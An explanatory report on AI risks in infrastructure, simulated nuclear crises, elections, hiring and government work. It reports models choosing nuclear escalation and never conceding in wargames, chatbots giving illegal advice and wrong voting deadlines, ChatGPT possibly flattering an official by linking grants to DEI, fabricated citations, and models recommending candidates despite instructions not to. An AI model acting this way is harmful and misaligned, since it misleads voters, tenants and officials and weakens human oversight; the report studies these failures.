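### Guidance for operators of infrastructure

On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. The guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they can make up plausible but false information.

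CISA's guidance does not rule out language models elsewhere. Plants typically use simpler predictive models close to the equipment, for instance to detect early signs of wear, and language models in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. CISA recommends sending data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. A model could then recommend a maintenance schedule but couldn't operate a valve.

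Where AI does influence equipment, the guidance calls for human involvement in important decisions and a way to return to manual control or conventional automation. It also says that human oversight has weaknesses, since false alarms distract operators and people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. If a system acts directly on equipment, a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

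Several recommendations would help with the problem that a seller doesn't know its customers' safeguards and a customer doesn't know when the model has changed. Plant operators should ask vendors where AI is built into their products, insist on being able to turn it off, and require the vendor to tell them if it finds that the AI can give improper advice.

The guidance is voluntary, and its worked example shows that an assessment can overlook the more serious failure. The example is a hypothetical system that predicts breakdowns of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed breakdown could be much worse, especially if staff had stopped making their own inspections.

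### Simulated nuclear crises

In military planning, a model's advice could contribute to a catastrophe even if a person makes the final decision. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models chose from 27 actions over a simulated 14-day crisis and were prone to sudden escalation. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

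| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme action.

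Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

These games are poor evidence about how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. Each game had a winner, which may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. The finding that these models consistently avoided concessions is more useful, because a staff officer who asks a model for options needs to see the ones that involve backing down.

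Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

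The results differ from those of Payne's games partly because models had more chances to use nuclear weapons in the games. An average game lasted about 16 turns, and a model with a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in 56% of games of that length. The games also had an opponent who could escalate, whereas the benchmark's scenarios ended after one answer.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, though only the order of the options and the randomness in the model had changed. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that advice may reasonably differ between countries, and that their questions have no correct answers. It is harder to justify giving the same country different advice when someone repeats the question. An adviser who asks only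 once may never learn that the model could easily have given a different answer.

These numbers can't be turned into a probability of war. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision about nuclear use to people. A model's influence would therefore pass through analysts, advisers and leaders, any of whom might reject its advice. The 2022 scheme puts a nuclear war in severity category 1, the same category as a single death, and has no way to record how much worse the war would be.

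### The dispute over weapons and human judgment

Companies and governments disagree more openly about conventional weapons. In 2026, Anthropic fought the US Department of Defense in court after the two disagreed about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the company was willing to let Claude help the United States fight wars, but not to let it conduct mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

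Court rulings so far have partly favored each side. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government's measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

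On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was weighing its options. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) describes the decision as a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

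These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier. They don't settle whether a model should be allowed to select and attack a target by itself.

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments and the law, not a private company, should decide how a country fights. A military also can't easily depend on a supplier that might object to a mission. The best argument for Anthropic's limit on killing is that the law may permit uses for which the model isn't reliable enough, and a seller often knows more than its customers about how its model fails.

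The engineering argument supports some limit of this kind. At a plant, a simple interlock can prevent many accidents because the rule is easy to state and a sensor can check it. No comparable device can determine whether the person in view is a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender or a farmer. A second system checking the first would need the same judgment and might make the same mistakes, which leaves a human as the main independent safeguard.

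A human safeguard can also exist in name only. Khlaaf criticizes companies and researchers who refer to a "human in the loop" without explaining that person's role. The follow-up lists "warm body" as one possible role, meaning someone whose presence matters more than their decisions. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each of 50 targets, and sees only the model's summary, may do little more than confirm the model's choices.

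Governments may also have reasons to reduce human control. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because a person can't easily call them off. Payne also reviews literature that raises the concern that machines may act faster than people can deliberate. A requirement for human judgment would therefore have to specify how much time the person gets, what information they see besides the model's recommendation, and whether they can refuse without being punished.

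## Audits of answers on voting, public services and job applicants

In elections, public services and hiring, a wrong answer from a language model usually deprives someone of a right or an opportunity, such as a vote, a benefit or a job interview. Most of the evidence about these errors comes from audit studies, in which researchers give a model prepared questions or cases and score its answers.

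### How an audit works

If a question has an official answer, researchers can score a model's answer against it. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on voting in ten US states. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a resident can vote by mail, and 5 leading questions that assumed something false or disputed. They asked each model every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before scoring the answers to the ordinary questions, they compiled a full correct answer to each question from official websites and reports of recent laws and court rulings. The possible ratings were complete and correct, correct but missing something the voter needed, outdated, or wrong.

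Nobody publishes the correct decision on a job application, so researchers who study hiring give the model two applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, and check whether the decision changes. Economists first used this method on human employers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that résumés with White-sounding names got more callbacks than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

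Small changes in a question's wording can affect an audit's score. Utah requires voters to put a four-digit identifier on a mail ballot, but officials still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 answers explained it.

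The date of an audit matters because both the rules and the products change. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In February 2026, midway through the second round, Google began replacing many of its written answers about elections with lists of links. An audit that ended in January would have described a product that many voters no longer saw.

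Companies also update the models. Researchers can detect changes in the answers by repeating a fixed set of questions, as they did in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), but they then can't adapt the questions to follow up on a surprising answer. A model can also answer the same question differently each time. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

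### Answers about how to vote

In January 2024, election officials and AI experts rated answers from several leading models for a study by the Institute for Advanced Study (2024). Most testers judged half of the answers inaccurate.

Several groups tested chatbots before the November 2026 US midterms. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, including elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm working for a nonprofit, asked seven chatbots real voters' questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county, as Schaul and Duncan (2026) describe in *We asked AI chatbots to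 make voter guides*.

| Test | Date | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Advanced Study | January 2024 | Questions voters might ask | Most testers rated the answer inaccurate | 50% overall, 20% for GPT-4 |
| States United Democracy Center, first round | September and October 2025 | Registration and election dates in six states | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% for Google, 8.2% for ChatGPT |
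| States United Democracy Center, second round | January and February 2026 | A wider range of questions in three states | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Published in May 2026 | Questions about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Ordinary voting questions in ten states | Outdated or wrong information | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
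| Dewey Square Group, in Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Real questions about how to vote | Outdated or wrong information | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Published in October 2026 | A voter guide for one address | The wrong congressional district, if the guide named one | 22% |

The rates don't show that chatbots became less accurate after February. States United asked mostly basic questions, and at least 79 of its 402 second-round responses were just lists of links, with no claims to check. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with new rules, lawsuits or past controversies, where outdated answers are more likely.

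An audit's results can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. When Forum AI counted bias and poor choice of sources as well as inaccuracy, 90% of the election answers failed. In the Post's test, ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named no district. Across all six chatbots, 48% of the guides gave no district and about 11% gave a wrong one.

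Differences between models were large. GPT-5.5 gave complete and correct answers to 89% of the English questions from de la Fuente and colleagues, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to question Meta's chatbot by hand but questioned the others through an API, which may lack safeguards that companies add to their consumer products.

### Which mistakes could cost a vote

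The clearest danger is a date that is too late. Claude gave overly late registration deadlines for voters in a Michigan district, and Muse Spark twice put Election Day on November 4, a day late. Five of the six models in the June test gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file. They said a voter had five business days after the election to fix the problem, but for 2026 the law allows five calendar days. A voter relying on the old rule would have expected to have until November 10, but the period ended on November 8.

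Other answers made voting seem harder than it was. Minnesota used to require the witness for an absentee ballot to be a notary or a registered voter in the state. Since 2024, any adult US citizen has been able to serve as a witness, but models often repeated the old rule. A voter whose only available witness was a citizen from another state might have given up.

Some models wrongly suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. Others did not mention provisional ballots, which officials set aside and count once they confirm that the voter is eligible. A voter without the required identification might go home without asking for one.

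By contrast, all six models gave an outdated answer about Pennsylvania in at least one language, but the error probably led to few lost votes. According to these answers, officials could reject a mail ballot just because its envelope had a missing or incorrect date, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. Most people who believed the outdated answer would have checked the date more carefully. An audit that counts outdated answers gives this mistake the same weight as the Arizona one.

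Dewey Square Group judged that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could cause someone to act too late, turn up to vote on the wrong date or leave out something the rules require. That is less than half of the 13.9% that were outdated or wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### Where the mistakes came from

Some of the wrong districts in the Post's test came from websites that appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT placed an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district after consulting one such site. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. He corrected the page. A website can thus publish one model's error, and another model can then repeat it with a citation that makes it look better supported.

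Citing official sources does not guarantee an accurate answer. The two most accurate models in the June test were GPT-5.5, which took 95% of its citations from government websites, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which took only 38%. Old pages on government sites may contribute to wrong answers, and de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for them.

Chatbots often told voters to check with the state, but the Post found that this advice usually appeared below hundreds of words of confident detail. This is the same weak control as the pharmacy's line telling customers to ask a doctor. A stronger control is to supply the model with correct information. OpenAI announced on October 20, in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that ChatGPT now used voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. The June test came too early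 to measure the effect. The Post still found significant errors in October, though it's unclear from its article how many of the guides came after the change.

### Advice on which party to choose

Some voters ask a chatbot whom to vote for. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older.

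The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. Its researchers created 1,500 fictitious voters and asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok to name the three parties that best matched each one, according to Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). They compared the results with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two Dutch websites that match people's answers on policy questions to the parties' positions.

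The chatbots' first choice was either the hard-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV accounted for about 30% of first choices and GroenLinks-PvdA for about 25%.

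Those percentages are hard to judge without knowing the mix of views among the 1,500 voters. But the chatbots also almost never put certain parties first, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), even when a voter's views exactly matched the party's. That result doesn't depend on the mix of voters.

These recommendations are an example of "social and political cues", or signals in a model's output about groups or political sides. A cue can favor one side without being false. If a chatbot calls one party's tax plan "bold" and a rival's similar plan "costly", both words may be defensible, but they still signal which party to prefer. The resulting loss is also hard to classify. A voter who picks a party on a false premise has suffered a consequential error (L4), while a bias that affects an entire electorate may erode democratic structures (L1).

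### When a chatbot's advice might be better than none

The Dutch authority urged voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, but a larger test gives some reason to think chatbots could help. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash data on 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. The data covered their views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate change, and how they rated each issue's importance. The model named one party for each voter.

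To score its choices, Atkinson and Saproza measured how closely each party's positions matched each voter's:

congruence = −(sum over the three issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A perfect match scores 0, and disagreement on an important issue lowers the score most. The party positions came from a survey of political scientists.

Gemini chose a party that matched the voter's views better than the one they had voted for in just over half of cases. It chose the same party for just over a third of voters and a worse match for about 12%. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. The least interested people also seldom use websites such as StemWijzer.

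The two studies differ mainly in what they compare the chatbot with. The Dutch authority compared it with tools built for the purpose, while Atkinson and Saproza mainly compared it with voters' own choices. That may be a lower standard, and it may also be unfair to voters, because someone who sensibly chose a party for its pension policy or its leader would look like a poor match on these three issues.

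Gemini's recommendations were also skewed. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, whereas a simple formula using the same three issues would have recommended it to about 19%. It recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to less than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula matched with another party on the right. Atkinson and Saproza could not determine the cause but suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data.

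Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models passages from German and Dutch parties and checked whether their descriptions of the parties' positions were faithful, impartial and suitably certain. On the German material, the models scored 97% when the evidence was clear but 80% when two passages contradicted each other. The models also tended to soften strong political language, which could make an extreme party seem more moderate than its own words do.

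A chatbot's answers may also depend on cues about the user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models stored "memories" about a fictional user, then asked about the midterms while keeping the search results the same. Over 3,000 trials, a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. Most election audits begin with a blank account, so they would miss this effect.

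Atkinson and Saproza note that OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when asked, but they found that models usually would if pressed. Such recommendations may be illegal in some countries. The campaign group Ekō found that four major chatbots recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, which violated electoral law according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

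### Benefits, tax and immigration

People also ask chatbots whether they qualify for a benefit, what they can deduct from their taxes, or whether they may work while a visa application is pending. The election audits suggest that these questions will be difficult for models. Models did worst in Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina, where voting rules have many conditions and have changed recently. Benefit rules are often similar. For example, whether a part-time job would end someone's housing assistance may depend on their state, income, household size and a change made last month.

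De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other civic information. Models can draw on plenty of good material about elections from voter guides, news coverage and fact-checkers, but far less on lower-profile procedures. This inference from elections doesn't provide an error rate for benefits, tax or immigration. Agencies publish detailed rules on all three, so a model that searches official pages might do reasonably well.

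In the June test, 71% of English answers about voting were complete and correct, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Most of the difference came from omissions. A similar gap would be especially serious in immigration advice, where an applicant might check an odd-looking filing date but wouldn't know to look for a required form that the answer left out.

Errors about public services also have different consequences from errors about voting. Someone who misses out on a benefit can often apply again or appeal, though they may lose months of payments. An immigrant who misses a filing deadline may have no second chance. An audit of answers about public services would therefore need to count the wrong answers and record what each one could lead to.

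### Models that screen applicants

Hiring and lending fall under "opportunity and livelihood". In hiring, both employers and applicants are rapidly adopting AI, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). A paired test can show whether a model treats two groups differently:

callback gap = share of White applicants the model would call back − share of Black applicants it would call back

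Because every applicant appears in both versions, only the pairs with different decisions affect the gap. Suppose the model calls back only the White version in 480 of 24,000 pairs and only the Black version in 240. The gap is (480 − 240) ÷ 24,000, or one percentage point. Finding gaps this small takes many pairs, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 for each model.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied loan decisions in *Hidden in the Reasons*, starting with real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023. They made 8,373 pairs of applications with identical finances, one for a home in a neighborhood with a non-White majority and the other for a home in a similar neighborhood with a White majority. Four small models that anyone can download judged every application under four sets of instructions, some of which told them to avoid bias, for a total of 267,936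 decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the reasons a model gives for denials as well as its approval rates, because the reasons can differ between groups even when approval rates don't. For example, a model could reject equal numbers of applicants from both neighborhoods, but the stated reason is high debt for one group and poor collateral for the other. The first group could pay off a credit card and apply again, while the second would have to choose a different house, although their finances are the same.

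Other tests have found little evidence of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, who varied only the name on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. They had planned 36 comparisons in advance, and none showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is necessary because, with 36 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, a completely unbiased model would still have about an 84% chance of producing at least one false alarm:

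1 − 0.95^36 ≈ 0.84

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the choice between having a model rate applicants individually and having it rank them against one another could affect the results about as much as the applicants' identity did. An audit that used ratings therefore gives little reassurance to an employer who ranks applicants.

Names are also only one way to signal a person's group. Tonneau and colleagues, whose study the same paper describes, used 14.8 million prompts to compare different signals for the same groups. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. A model might give the same answers for two names but different answers for two dialects or neighborhoods, so a test that changes only names can't show that a model is fair.

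### The same mistake, many times

A single wrong answer about voting would usually be category 3 or 4 in the 2022 scheme, but the same wrong answer given to thousands of people would be category 2.

An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. Suppose that 1,000 voters in each of the 435 congressional districts ask a chatbot how to vote, and 5.9% of them, about 25,700 people, receive a misleading answer. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 59 voters in each district are misled, and they probably support different parties. If the chatbot instead gives the wrong deadline for 26 districts and is right everywhere else, all 1,000 voters who asked in each of those districts are misled. The second pattern is much more likely to affect a close race, though everyone who loses a vote is wronged in either case.

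The audits suggest that some mistakes are concentrated in particular questions and languages. Nearly every model had the wrong Arizona deadline, so checking with a second chatbot would often have confirmed the error. Spanish speakers received more outdated or wrong answers than English speakers, so they could be at a disadvantage even if the average error rate was modest.

Hiring has the same problem. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten companies, each with a 50% chance of rejecting her. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 1,000. If they all use one model that gives them all the same answer, the chance is 50%. A small bias also adds up over many applications. If the callback rate for a disadvantaged group is one percentage point lower, a million applications from that group would produce 10,000 fewer callbacks. The 2022 table would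 probably count those lost callbacks as consequential errors, not as discrimination.

Audits measure only the first part of the path to these losses. For voting, the rest would look like this:

votes lost = people who ask × share who get a misleading answer × share of those who then fail to vote because of it

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people ask chatbots about voting. Schaul and Duncan cite one in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The audits estimate how often the answers are wrong, but none of them measured how often people act on a wrong answer. A voter who reads that Election Day is November 4 will probably see the right date elsewhere, but an Arizona voter who asks about a mismatched signature might have no reason to doubt the chatbot. Election offices could help to measure how often voters rely on wrong answers by asking people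 who miss a deadline where they got the date.

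## Documented cases of language models in government work

Cases from government work show more than audits do about what happens after a model makes a mistake. In some, an official chatbot misinformed the public. In others, officials relied on a model to decide what to fund or whom to prosecute. In still others, machine-written text flooded a public process.

Journalists, courts and opponents exposed most of these cases because something had gone wrong. The cases can't show how often government use fails, because they leave out both routine successes, such as a correctly summarized letter, and failures that nobody noticed.

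### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City began piloting a chatbot to help business owners deal with city government. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a website meant to simplify access to public services. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) described it as the city's first citywide AI chatbot.

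Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's chatbot in early 2024. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot*, the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips. Both practices are illegal in New York.

Mayor Eric Adams said he had told his team to fix the problems, but THE CITY (2024) reported that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behavior a week after the story appeared. The city had changed the page's notice to call the chatbot "a beta product" and tell users to check its answers and not treat them as legal advice. Such a notice is the weakest kind of control, like the pharmacy's line about asking a doctor. Telling users to check the answers also defeats the chatbot's purpose, because an owner who could easily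 check the law would not need to ask.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, on an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about bereavement refunds led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," Kim said. The city chatbot's errors were in one way worse, because the people most at risk were tenants and waiters who had never used it. Air Canada's customer had received the wrong answer directly and could sue over the lost money. A New York tenant could complain about a landlord's refusal, but neither she nor the housing authorities would have known to report the chatbot.

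The reporters' tests recorded what the chatbot wrote, so they don't show how many landlords or employers followed its advice. Nearly two years later, the New York City Comptroller (2026) concluded in an audit that the chatbot still appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. The Comptroller also called MyCity, which had cost $100 million, poorly managed.

In January 2026, New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to end the city's AI chatbot, mainly to save money. He put its cost at about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The chatbot had stayed online for about 22 months after the first reports that it gave illegal advice, although the city could have switched it off at any time.

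### Humanities grants canceled with ChatGPT's help

The most detailed record of officials using a model to make decisions comes from a lawsuit over grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Scholarly associations, authors and others sued after the US government canceled more than 1,400 NEH grants in April 2025. In its ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) used emails and sworn testimony to reconstruct how officials made the decisions.

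Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh ran the review as employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office created by President Trump. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. NEH staff had already rated how closely each grant related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox then looked for reasons to cancel grants that the staff had marked "not applicable".

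Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation in under 120 characters total. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT's answers linked all of these projects to DEI:

- a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes
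- a whaling museum's plan for a pavilion with a whale skeleton
- the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York
- an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law"

The judge, Colleen McMahon, suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is speculation, and the prompt alone may explain the answers. The phrase "relate at all" encourages a yes for even the faintest connection, and 120 characters leave little space to express uncertainty.

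The decision legally belonged to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he noticed that some of them showed no connection to DEI. On April 1, he asked DOGE to let those projects continue, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the cancellation letters from an outside email account, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. A knowledgeable person had found errors in ChatGPT's output but could not get them corrected.

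The letter quoted in the ruling cited the president's agenda and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. After the grantees sued, the government produced its first official record of the decision, which had 27 documents and contained nothing about AI. The court found the record incomplete and ordered more disclosure. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed how DOGE had used ChatGPT. A grantee who had written to the agency to object instead of suing could not have known what to challenge.

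The review labeled grants as DEI using both staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers, and the government canceled 1,057 grants solely because of that label. It canceled more than 300 others without the label because they dated from the Biden administration. Only about 40 grants from those years survived, so a "no" from ChatGPT would probably not have saved a grant like the whaling museum's.

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and that canceling them for their perceived viewpoints violated the Constitution. The ruling did not depend on whether the labels were accurate. According to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, the government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".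 The Miami Herald quotes her finding that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons.

The court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations 13 months after they took effect, but this did not restore every project. The National Endowment for the Humanities' (NEH) *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) requires grantees to apply for reinstatement and warns that processing may take several months. NEH will extend deadlines but provide no extra money, and it may refuse an organization that can no longer find qualified staff. One plaintiff said she had arranged leave from Howard University and given up other fellowships because she was relying on her grant, and reinstatement cannot restore those opportunities.

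The government appealed on July 6. It must comply with the ruling during the appeal, according to ACLS, an association of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs.

### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

DOGE had used a similar method at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US military. An executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and the VA had about 90,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, told ProPublica that reviewing them by hand in that time was impossible. He started work on March 17, 2025, and finished the first version of an AI tool the next day.

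The tool instructed a language model to mark a contract as "munchable", meaning a candidate for cancellation, if it didn't directly support patient care. ProPublica obtained the code and prompts and found that the prompts didn't explain how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires. The model also received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, which contain little more than summary information. It marked part of the agency's procurement system as munchable. A more capable model might have recognized that mistake, but it still could not have read the pages Lavingia left out.

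According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA canceled about 600 in total. These numbers do not show how many cancellations the tool caused. The canceled contracts included some for gene-sequencing devices used in cancer research and tools for improving nursing care. The VA had not disclosed the AI's role in choosing targets.

Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the list. The VA's press secretary praised DOGE's vetting, while Lavingia told ProPublica, "I'm sure mistakes were made." Scott Amey, a lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight, told ProPublica that he doubted the VA had done the work needed to establish that the canceled contracts were wasteful or duplicated others. If it had not, a mistaken cancellation might go unnoticed until nurses found that their equipment no longer worked.

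### Invented facts in official documents

A model can also influence a decision through a document that officials trust. Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the rules and software used to penalize unemployed people who miss their obligations. The report, dated July 4, 2025, cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

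Neither Deloitte nor the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations caught the invented sources before publication. An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors and contacted a journalist. When the journalist's questions reached the department, it asked Deloitte to respond the same day. The department replaced the report on September 26, describing the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte apologized in October (Deloitte, 2025). It refunded more than A$97,000, or roughly 22%, of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

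The known harm was mostly wasted money and lost trust. Because the department published the report with its footnotes, any reader could look up a cited paper and find that it didn't exist. The same invented quotation in a confidential legal memo might have gone unnoticed long enough to affect people's benefits.

Errors in a prosecutor's filing directly threaten the defendant. In August 2026, a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-based errors in four Nevada County criminal cases, according to *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026). CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI* describes the allegation that prosecutors used AI that made up facts. Courts are better protected against such errors than most government offices because defense lawyers have the right and a strong reason to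 check filings. The protection is weaker for defendants whose lawyers don't have time to look up every citation, and for those who plead guilty before anyone does.

### Mass comments against clean-air rules

Public agencies often ask for comments before adopting a rule, and language models make it easy to submit thousands. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, voted on rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid fees of $50 to $500 when they sold gas appliances, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

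Most items on the agency's agenda receive fewer than ten comments, but the proposed clean heat rules drew more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The Los Angeles Times established this from public records, and agency staff confirmed it, according to the version of the article in Government Technology. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. Takemura (2026), in *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*, cites the newspaper's conclusion that the comments "almost certainly" influenced the board.

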